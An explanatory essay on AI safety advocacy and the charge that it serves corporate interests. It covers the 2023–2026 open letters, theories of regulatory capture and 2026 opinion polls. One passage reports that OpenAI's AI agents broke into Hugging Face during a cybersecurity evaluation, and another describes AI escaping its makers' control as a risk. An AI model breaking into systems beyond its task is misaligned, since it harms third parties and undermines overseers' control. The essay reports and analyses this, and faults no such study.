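# The uneven public influence of AI safety advocacy, and the charge that it serves corporate or regulatory interests

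## The warnings, who gives them, and four charges against them

AI safety advocates are people and groups who campaign for measures against catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that artificial intelligence causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. This could happen through misuse, for example if terrorists created a deadly pathogen with an AI system's help. It could also happen if an AI system pursued aims that its makers never intended and they could no longer stop it. Some advocates work for independent campaign groups, some for universities, and others for frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind).

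The warnings have been prominent since 2023, but their influence is uneven. Sanger and Volz reported in the New York Times in September 2026 that computer scientists had grown increasingly alarmed over the summer, and that Washington had offered almost no substantive response. Congress had held hearings on AI in earlier years, and members of both parties had voiced concern, but little had resulted.

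Critics also dispute whom the warnings serve. Many of them care most about present harms, meaning damage that people attribute to AI products already in use. An essay in Scientific American begins with wrongful arrests, which can happen when face-recognition software matches a photograph to the wrong person and the police act on the match. It goes on to deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. The essay describes these harms as the real threat and the end of humanity as an imagined one.

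### The warnings from 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published in March, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose the pause if the labs did not agree quickly. Its 31,810 signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported that executives of the major AI developers did not sign.

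Those executives did sign the next statement, a single sentence released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, along with academic researchers such as Bengio and Stuart Russell. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement contains no demand, and signing it committed nobody to a pause, a law or a new agency, which is probably part of the reason company heads and people who wanted to restrain them could agree on it.

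Governments took up this language for a while, but in 2025 they turned towards competition. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, and the international summits, which had begun in 2023 as meetings on AI safety, resumed in Paris as the AI Action Summit. Trump's priorities were the same in September 2026. Sanger and Volz recount that when a reporter raised human extinction, he said he was not concerned about it and worried instead about failing to "win AI".

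In autumn 2025, campaigners at the Future of Life Institute went further with a second open letter, calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories soon after the launch, including five Nobel laureates, and the list later passed 134,000.

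On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the frontier developers published a letter of their own, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They reasoned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown. The letter had 1,171 signatures at first, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) put the number at 1,324 by 2 August.

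News reports have made the employees' request sound stronger than it was. Sanger and Volz wrote that the signatories "called for the industry to slow down", but they asked only for the tools that would make slowing down possible. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories. He told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they want to be able to pause later and do not want a pause now.

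Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he said the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and suggested that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

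"The AI safety movement" is a loose label. The campaign groups want binding limits, up to a prohibition, while most of the employees seem to want an option for later. The executives talk about slowing down together but keep building. Altman said after the break-in that the industry may have to pace development, and Amodei published an essay that September in favour of a global slowdown. Academic researchers are spread across all these positions. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and one of his worries at the time was misuse by bad actors. Some advocates regard the safety-minded companies as part of the problem. The commentator Liron Shapira grants that Anthropic's staff are sincere, but argues that by building AI they make it acceptable for anybody to build it (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

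### Four charges

Critics often run several accusations together. There are at least four:

- The *capture claim*: companies use safety warnings to obtain rules that protect the leading firms from competitors. The name comes from regulatory capture, an outcome in which industry influence makes public rules, or their absence, serve the industry against the public interest.
- The *marketing claim*: warnings of dangerous power advertise the product and attract investment.
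- The *distraction claim*: talk of future catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present harms.
- The *cover claim*: companies stress distant dangers in order to avoid responsibility for harms that their products cause now.

The capture claim comes mostly from investors and officials who favour fast development. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) titled a section of his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI". He explained the comparison in an interview (Fortune, 2023). Baptists wanted the United States to ban alcohol because they sincerely thought it was ruining the country's morals, while bootleggers wanted the ban because they expected to get rich selling alcohol illegally. He said AI regulation also has sincere believers, as well as big companies that would profit as a cartel. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead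 adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a "frenzy" of state rules that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Amodei rejected the accusation within days (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

There is a real commercial conflict behind this. On 24 July 2026, Willison notes, a letter appeared in defence of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Microsoft organised it, and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia and Amazon. They argued that relying on a few closed models would weaken competition and leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. OpenAI, which also sells closed models, signed a little late,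 and its chief scientist then signed the employees' letter as well. It is hard to find a single industry interest here, so anyone who makes the capture claim has to say which company would gain and from which rule.

The marketing claim is about customers and investors. The technology columnist Brian Merchant wrote in the Los Angeles Times in March 2023, before the extinction statement, that for someone in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves ...". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Vice that the warnings looked like a media stunt meant to make the technology seem more powerful than it is and to take the focus off the harm it was already doing. The first purpose is the marketing claim, and the second is the distraction claim. Coxon had the marketing claim in mind when he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt."

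The distraction claim belongs chiefly to researchers who study present harms. Timnit Gebru, the founder of the research institute DAIR, and her co-authors answered the pause letter within days. In the reply, DAIR_PLACEHOLDER

DAIR (2023) objected that signatories of the AI pause letter had focused on imagined "powerful digital minds" and ignored worker exploitation, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. It called for transparency rules and for holding the builders of AI systems accountable for what those systems produce.

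The two sides were closer on policy than their tone suggests. The pause letter's signatories had also asked for liability for harm caused by AI and for watermarks on synthetic media, and Gebru and her co-authors welcomed the watermarks. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter that addressed both present harms and emerging threats. The distraction claim could still be true, because a campaign can ask for both things and get coverage for only one. The claim depends on how audiences and lawmakers respond to the warnings, which can't be determined from the letters alone.

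*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the distraction claim into steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, and lets companies steer the discussion towards the future. These effects are then said to distract from real harms. The paper replies that executives are prominent in policy debates probably because they already had money and power, and that warnings of catastrophe may strengthen the case for regulating AI now, because they add to the list of things that could go wrong. These replies are judgements about what is likely, without measurements. A Nature editorial of June 2023 took the opposite view, that doomsday talk encourages investment and weakens the arguments for regulation.

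AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, makes the cover claim most directly. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. Cigarette makers answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives respond by talking about future dangers, which makes current ones look small and the executives look like the only people able to handle the technology. As evidence, he points out that the open letters appeared while European politicians were negotiating a law on documented problems such as discrimination, and that by September 2023 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the extinction statement and praising voluntary rules.

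The timing fits his account, but it also fits others, including that von der Leyen simply found the scientists convincing. The pause letter is even weaker evidence for his account, because the heads of the major developers had not signed it.

His colleagues Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, offer a reason why distant risks would suit a company. Its profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't, so the warning costs nothing today. That seems right for speeches and research grants, but wrong for a six-month halt in training, which would cost a frontier developer a great deal. Müller and Spielkamp also say that they take long-term risks seriously, so one can make the cover claim without thinking the danger is imaginary.

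### How the charges come apart

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) distinguishes people who warn of existential risk from two groups of opponents: accelerationists, who see regulation as a threat to innovation, and critical scholars, who put present harms first. Both groups accuse the same companies, but of nearly opposite conduct. If the capture claim is true, companies should be seeking strict rules, especially ones that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. The cover claim fits companies that avoid rules. Sacks complained that Anthropic's warnings had produced too much regulation, while Kayser-Bril complains that the industry's warnings have produced too little.

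A company could still do both, by supporting a licence for the largest models and resisting liability for its chatbot. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Hall et al., 2026) combines the charges in roughly this way, and argues that alarm can justify both more corporate investment and regulation that entrenches existing power. Each part of the combined charge then needs its own evidence, because a record of lobbying for a licence would support the capture claim but would not show that the company resisted liability for its chatbot.

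Unlike the other three claims, the distraction claim does not require a bad motive. A professor with no shares or consulting contracts could draw attention away from wrongful arrests by speaking engagingly about extinction. The marketing claim could be true even if no lawmaker listened, provided that customers and investors did. It could also be false while the capture claim was true, if the warnings frightened customers away but still won the companies protective rules.

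### Motive and truth

Suppose Altman would have signed the extinction statement whether or not the danger was real, because signing was good for OpenAI. His signature would then be evidence of neither danger nor safety, and it shouldn't change a reader's estimate of the risk. Changing that estimate would take other evidence, such as how AI systems behave in tests or the judgement of people with less to gain.

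The same discount for self-interest applies to people who offer reassurance. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, blamed the alarm of September 2026 on the cybersecurity industry, and Sacks called Coxon's warnings a coordinated media operation, according to Sanger and Volz. Huang has a commercial interest in how dangerous people think AI is, as Amodei does.

Sincerity does not show that the warnings are true either. Albergotti, a technology journalist with long experience of corporate spin, judged that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". He may well be right, but they could still be mistaken about AI. Hubinger puts the risk of mass extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Nobody can check that figure today, and it could be correct even if publicising it brought Anthropic new customers.

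(Correction: the stray marker "DAIR_PLACEHOLDER" in the paragraph on the distraction claim is a drafting error and should be deleted; the sentence reads correctly without it.)

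## What the theory of regulatory capture predicts

The capture claim applies an old idea from economics to AI companies. Since the 1970s, scholars have argued about how often industries get the rules they want, how they get them, and what would prove that they had done so. Some of this work supports the claim about AI, and some casts doubt on it.

### Stigler's market for rules

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. He was opposing the view that governments regulate to protect the public and that harmful rules are mistakes. Scholars have identified the idea of "regulatory capture" with him ever since, though he never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of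 Economic Regulation”*.

The argument begins with the government's power to coerce, which companies lack. A government can use that power to give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler expected an industry to prefer barriers against newcomers to cash, since a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. His example was the US quota system for imported oil. By his figures, the quotas cost consumers 5 billion dollars a year in higher prices, when 2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. But the existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every new entrant.

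Voters put up with this because the benefits are concentrated and the costs are dispersed. Five billion dollars spread over some 200 million Americans was about 25 dollars each, and few people will study oil policy to save 25 dollars. The refiners had far more at stake and were few enough to organise. Stigler took this point about organising from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Politicians need votes and money, and a representative who turns down ten industries makes ten determined opponents, while the voters who gained from those refusals may never notice.

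In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) makes the same argument about technology law. He expects the largest technology companies to shape any statute written specifically for AI, and would rather let courts apply existing law on fraud, contracts and injury.

Stigler's own evidence was uneven. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not approved a new trunk airline since it was created in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana set a 7,000-pound load limit for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but a 14,000-pound limit for trucks that served only one. These cases fit the theory well. He also tested whether larger and more urban occupations had won licensing laws earlier, but more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant.

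Stigler thought politics gave small firms more influence than the market did, a point that people who use his theory against the big AI companies tend to leave out. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of their daily oil use and the largest only 3.8 per cent. He also expected an industry to struggle to win a rule it favoured when the losers could organise. A licensing rule for large AI models would probably meet that kind of resistance. Nvidia, Amazon and the other companies that signed the July 2026 letter defending open-weight models can organise more easily than 200 million consumers with 25 dollars each at stake.

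### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s. He expected companies to welcome his efforts to cut costs, but some were afraid that he would succeed. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained their attitude with the comparison that Andreessen later used. In his version, the laws closed bars and liquor stores only on Sundays, which rid the bootleggers of their legal competitors for the day. Baptists and bootleggers could both support the laws without ever having met. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them, and the bootleggers had money to spend on politics.

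The theory is more useful for predicting the details of regulation. Yandle (1999), in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, noted that a bootlegger would never support a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, though a Baptist might, because the bootlegger wants less competition and just as much drinking. Yandle's best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive scrubbers (devices that clean smoke) at every new coal-fired power plant, even if the plant burned clean coal. This pleased most environmental groups. It also pleased the producers of dirty eastern coal, because cleaner western coal lost much of its advantage. Yandle lists stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, and exemptions for existing businesses, as clues that bootleggers influenced a rule.

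A licence that frontier AI developers could easily get and newcomers could not would shield those developers from competition, as Sunday closing laws shield bootleggers from legal sellers. The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter called for in 2023 was closer to a ban on drinking, which would hurt bootleggers too. The pause would have stopped the leading companies' next models while letting rivals below GPT-4's level catch up.

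The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and established AI companies as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere. It argues that fear of AI gives politicians a moral reason to act, that companies supply the expertise lawmakers lack, and that the resulting rules are hardest on small firms and firms that don't exist yet. It says the outcome is the same as if the industry had lobbied for the rules directly.

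That may be true of the outcome, but an accusation of capture is also about how the rule was made. If advocates persuaded a legislature by themselves and a large company happened to profit, the rule might still be bad, but the company would not have captured anything. R Street shows why an AI company might want protective rules, but it doesn't identify a company that obtained them.

### Weaker rules and shared assumptions

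Stigler and Yandle were mostly concerned with companies that want more regulation. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, observe that much of the public worry in recent decades has been about the opposite, which they call corrosive capture, where companies get rules weakened, left unenforced or removed. One method is federal preemption, a national law or order that blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies used it to exempt the lenders they supervised from state mortgage laws. Carpenter and Moss think companies can agree more easily on weakening rules than on creating barriers to entry, because lower costs please nearly everyone in an industry, while a barrier to entry hurts some of its members. The cover claim implies corrosive capture, whereas Andreessen's cartel is the kind that Stigler described.

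Companies can also influence officials without paying or threatening them. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asked why US bank regulators had so often sided with the banks in the two decades before the crisis of 2007. He didn't think self-interest fully explained it. He argued that officials more readily accept a view from people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status and people in their social circle. In an experiment he cites, participants offered more money to players whom the experimenters had labelled "stars", effectively at random, after a trivia quiz. He also reports that in 2010 an official from the agency that supervised a bank told one of its executives, "No, I'm one of you," when the executive mistook the official for a member of the new consumer protection agency.

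Something similar could easily happen with AI. An official who admires the researchers at a frontier developer might absorb their fear of catastrophe, and one who spends evenings with technology investors might absorb their confidence. Kwak says that proof of cultural capture will be impossible in most cases, and concedes again in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that the data are hard to find and that regulatory decisions always have more than one sufficient explanation. Cultural capture could explain both an official who fears AI and one who doesn't, so it doesn't support the capture claim until somebody shows which contacts changed which decision.

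### What would count as proof

Stigler later wrote that one should deduce the intended effects of a policy from its actual effects. Carpenter and Moss think this makes capture far too easy to find. Every regulation leaves somebody better off, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, so anyone who looks for winners will succeed. They ask an accuser for three things:

- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to dispute;
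- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

This standard is hard to meet. Among American cases, the airline board that impressed Stigler comes closest, but even there Carpenter and Moss find industry action hard to prove. They admit that their standard may miss some real capture, but believe that false diagnoses are the more common error.

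Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of a regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without the rule, or with a completely new one. Later in the same book, they write that most regulation is probably weakly captured and that they suspect strong capture is much rarer. Repeal makes sense only for strong capture, and not always then, because the better remedy for a rule that companies have weakened may be a stronger rule.

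*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts this literature to AI, defining capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Both conditions must hold, so a law that companies lobbied for is not capture if it serves the public interest. The outcome can be a rule that is too strict, a rule that is too weak or no rule at all. Most of the policy experts interviewed for the paper were more worried about weak or absent rules.

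The two-part definition is easier to satisfy than Carpenter and Moss's because it doesn't mention intent. Suppose Anthropic's leaders lobbied for a licence because they sincerely believed it would prevent a disaster, and they got it, but it only kept out competitors. That would be capture under the two-part definition but not under Carpenter and Moss's, which requires a company to push *knowingly* against the public interest. When Sacks accuses Anthropic of a "strategy", he is making the stronger charge, which requires evidence of intent.

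### A compliance cost of 10 million dollars

The usual explanation of how safety rules protect large companies is that compliance has fixed costs. A hypothetical example shows when this explanation holds. Suppose a law requires every AI developer, whatever its size, to spend 10 million dollars a year on testing, audits and paperwork, and that every developer would otherwise keep 20 per cent of its revenue as profit.

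A cost of 10 million dollars is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with 10 billion dollars in revenue, and it lowers that company's profit from 2 billion to 1.99 billion. For a company with 20 million in revenue, the same cost is 50 per cent of revenue, a share 500 times as large. It turns a profit of 4 million into a loss of 6 million, so the company closes or sells itself to a larger one.

But the large company hasn't necessarily gained. If it took over all of the small company's customers, it would earn an extra 4 million a year, less than the 10 million the law costs it, so it would need the customers of three such companies to come out ahead. It could also use the weaker competition to raise its prices. An increase of just over 0.1 per cent would cover the cost if no customers left, so a large company could profit from the law quite easily in a market where small firms had been holding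 prices down.

Now suppose that the law exempts companies with less than 500 million dollars in revenue.

| Yearly revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost if firms under $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% of revenue | 0.1% of revenue |
| $510 million | 2% | 2% |
| $490 million | 2% | 0 |
| $20 million | 50% | 0 |

The start-up bears no compliance costs, so the largest company is at a slight disadvantage against it. The costs weigh most heavily on a company just above the revenue threshold. With $510 million in revenue, it earns $92 million after compliance, while a competitor with $490 million earns $98 million. A company just below the threshold would therefore reduce its profit by growing past it, unless it could reach $550 million. Relative to revenue, the company just above the threshold also bears about twenty times the burden of the $10 billion company,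 and it is probably a more serious rival to that company than the start-up is.

An exemption therefore moves the barrier from entry to growth. Lawmakers could lower that barrier by making the duties increase gradually with size. The largest firm would lose its advantage if costs rose in proportion to revenue, as they might if most of the work were monitoring customers' use. Revenue is also a poor measure of size in AI, because a start-up with 20 million dollars in sales may have raised a billion from investors and can afford 10 million for compliance.

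These effects occur even when a rule is worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two examples from Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed expensive new safety rules on banks, and many smaller banks left the business.

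### The capture claim, premise by premise

The capture claim is true of a particular AI rule only if the leading companies gain from the rule, sought it for that reason, and obtained it, and the public is worse off as a result.

Whether companies gain from a rule depends on its text and on what would have happened without it. A company might support a mild law that costs it money because it expects a harsher one. R Street itself lists this among the reasons for companies to get involved. In a famous 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created a railway commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". This kind of gain comes from a weak rule and hurts no competitor. Carpenter and Moss add that historians have made too much of the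 letter, which proves only what Olney expected to happen.

Most accusations of capture go no further than motive. Carpenter and Moss quote a P. D. James character who remarks that every death is suspicious if one looks only at motive. R Street argues that AI companies have good reason to want protection, since five or six of them have taken turns in the lead, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80 per cent since 2023. But any company in a competitive market has reason to want protection.

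A company's profit from a regulation doesn't prove that the company brought it about. In the early 1990s, courts and agencies closed more than 5 million acres of federal forest to logging to protect the northern spotted owl. Timber prices soared, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had to restrict logging on only 320,000 acres of its own, reported an 81 per cent rise in quarterly profits. Yandle treats this as a bootlegger's triumph. He mentions that the company paid biologists to look for owls on land it didn't own. That is suggestive, but far from showing that the courts ruled as they did because of Weyerhaeuser.

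By late 2026 Congress had passed no general law on catastrophic AI risk, so no frontier developer had obtained from it the rule that the capture claim describes. In Congress, the claim can only be that a company tried to obtain one, which would still be some evidence of its motives. For state laws, by contrast, an accuser has to show which clauses a company changed. Wei and colleagues warned in 2024 against announcing that AI policy "has already been captured" while the debates were still under way.

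The last premise, that the public is worse off, is the one most often taken for granted. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that the public interest could be measured by asking what Congress intended in the statutes it has passed. There is no general AI safety statute to use in this way, so the accuser has to weigh harms and benefits directly. A rule that made a catastrophe even slightly less likely could justify a considerable loss of competition, but the same rule would be a waste if the danger were imaginary. Nobody can establish the premise without some view on whether the warnings are correct, so the capture claim can't justify dismissing them unexamined, though people often use it that way.

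### Are safety rules especially easy to capture?

In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, published in *AI & Society* in August 2025, the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture and that only a few authors have tried to warn of this. He argues that captured safety rules would cause a variety of harms and injustices. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the paper, the reasons for this potential are the technical complexity of AI, the high stakes and the concentration of power in a few companies.

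Regulatory capture is plausible in AI safety because officials who can't judge whether a model is dangerous have to ask the people who built it. Officials are also less likely to question a rule if they believe lives depend on it.

But complexity and concentration help a company that wants weak rules just as much. It can tell officials that a test is technically impossible, and they will have trouble checking. Metcalf defines capture as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. That definition fits a company that wins a protective licence better than one that stops a law from passing. His argument is also about vulnerability to capture. The case studies in Carpenter and Moss's book include agencies that looked vulnerable too, such as the Food and Drug Administration, and find that checks on industry influence had kept capture far from complete.

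Another practical objection is that regulators need technical knowledge that companies have, so some closeness is unavoidable. Reiss (2014), a legal scholar, argues that calling such contact "capture" condemns it in advance and hides its benefits. These objections don't refute Metcalf, whose stated aim is to urge caution, but they suggest that the caution should apply equally to the companies that lobby against safety rules.

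### Accusations that serve the accuser

A company that would have to pay to comply with a safety rule can oppose it by calling it capture. This is a clever public argument because it turns people's distrust of big business against regulation of big business. It is also easy to make, since the accuser can point to a competitor's obvious interest and leave out its own. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations for this reason, including statements by Andreessen and by Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. Well before the debate about AI, Carpenter and Moss noticed that people who make casual claims of capture often go on to demand that the government abandon a rule it could reform.

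The theory also applies to the accusers. Investors and technology companies that want no rules are few, rich and well organised, while the people who would benefit from a safety rule are numerous and mostly not paying attention. In Stigler's terms, these conditions make it easier for a small group to get its way at the public's expense.

Private alternatives deserve the same suspicion. R Street would rather leave AI governance to competing private bodies, such as insurers and voluntary standard-setters, which it thinks would lose business if their assurances proved worthless. But Wei and colleagues include private regulators among the intermediaries through which companies can influence policy. A self-interested accuser can still be right, and a rule that Andreessen dislikes may indeed serve a cartel.

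### Observations that would separate the theories

A company's positions on particular clauses are better evidence of its motives than its general statements for or against regulation, which fit every theory here. If leading AI companies wanted barriers to entry, they should support licences and fixed duties, resist exemptions for small firms, and lose interest in a bill once an amendment removed its burden on competitors. If they believed their own warnings, they should sometimes support measures that burden them more than their rivals, such as limits on the largest models. Such support wouldn't be conclusive, since a company might back such a measure because it was sure the measure would fail.

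If capture were corrosive instead, large and small companies would mostly lobby on the same side, for preemption, delay, voluntary standards and narrow definitions, and laws would end up weaker than their first drafts. To test for cultural capture, one would compare officials who have close ties to AI companies with similar officials who don't, and check whether the first group adopts the companies' views even when they have no job or donation to gain.

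If a law passes and creates a barrier to entry, fewer new developers should enter the market and the steep fall in prices should end, especially for services that the law covers. These effects would establish who gained, but an investigator would need drafts, correspondence and lobbying records from before the vote to establish that the winners had arranged the outcome.

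## What polls show about public fear, priorities and trust

Stigler's theory works best when voters aren't paying attention, but AI got plenty of attention in 2026, and most Americans were worried about it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38 per cent "very" and 35 per cent "somewhat"). 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent opposed it, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies. The university interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026), the same month Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

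Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, and 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a CBS News survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that most people worried that AI would harm people on its own, and even more worried about humans misusing it. Catastrophic AI risk includes both dangers, so the 52 per cent who chose misuse weren't rejecting warnings about it.

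### How the wording changes the answers

Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred could reasonably answer "somewhat concerned". Other pollsters asked for something closer to an estimate. Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico in mid-September, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the graded answers. In October, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post whether several dangers of AI were a "high risk", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

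| Pollster | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Somewhat or very concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Public First | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
| Ipsos | There is a high risk of human extinction from AI | 33% |
| Public First | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

The 73 per cent figure is best understood as a measure of unease. Perhaps a third of Americans consider extinction a serious prospect, which is still remarkable.

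More of Ipsos's respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73 per cent), eliminating many jobs (65 per cent), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62 per cent) and increasing inequality (54 per cent). This order is some evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from nearer harms, but it doesn't refute it. People might have worried even more about jobs if they had never heard about extinction, and the claim is also about lawmakers and journalists.

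Support for a pause depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the pause letter, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent wanted a pause and 31 per cent wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent chose to slow down. Many people who accept a pause when a poll offers no other restraint probably prefer something milder. That puts the typical American closer to the executives who talk about pacing development than to the groups that want a ban.

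The gap between negative and positive views of AI also depends heavily on whether a poll offers a middle answer. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for the website Our World in Data. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52 per cent of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 per cent were more excited, and 37 per cent chose the middle answer, that they were equally concerned and excited. The gap was 43 points. In Ipsos's October poll, where nearly everyone took a side, 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good, a gap of 15 points.

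The middle option can't explain the whole difference, because being excited about AI isn't the same as thinking it is good for society. But it does seem to attract more people who would otherwise have answered positively than negatively, so including one would help a campaigner show that hardly anyone likes AI. Still, negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

Opinion on the speed of AI depends less on which answers a poll offers. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent thought the pace was about right, 2 per cent thought it was too slow and 16 per cent weren't sure. In the autumn poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll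 finds* (2026), nearly everyone chose one of the first three answers, with 64 per cent saying "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". The "too fast" share was almost the same in both polls, so people who are unsure apparently don't switch to that answer when "not sure" isn't offered.

### Random samples and polls with a client

Roser counted only surveys with probability samples, for which the pollster selects people at random. Quinnipiac dials randomly generated phone numbers. The other four surveys used standing online panels, whose members the pollsters had recruited at random, mostly by writing to random addresses. That excluded opt-in panels, whose members sign themselves up. Pollsters can weight an opt-in sample to match the population's proportions of women, graduates and Trump voters, but they can't easily correct for whatever made people join, or for those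 who answer without reading the questions. Roser's example is an opt-in poll in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3 per cent agreed.

A large sample doesn't make up for a lack of random selection. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) is based on 5,154 adults, over four times as many as Quinnipiac interviewed, but they were not a probability sample. It found that 59 per cent favoured strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25 per cent favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation. The main reason to believe this result is that polls using random samples point in a similar direction.

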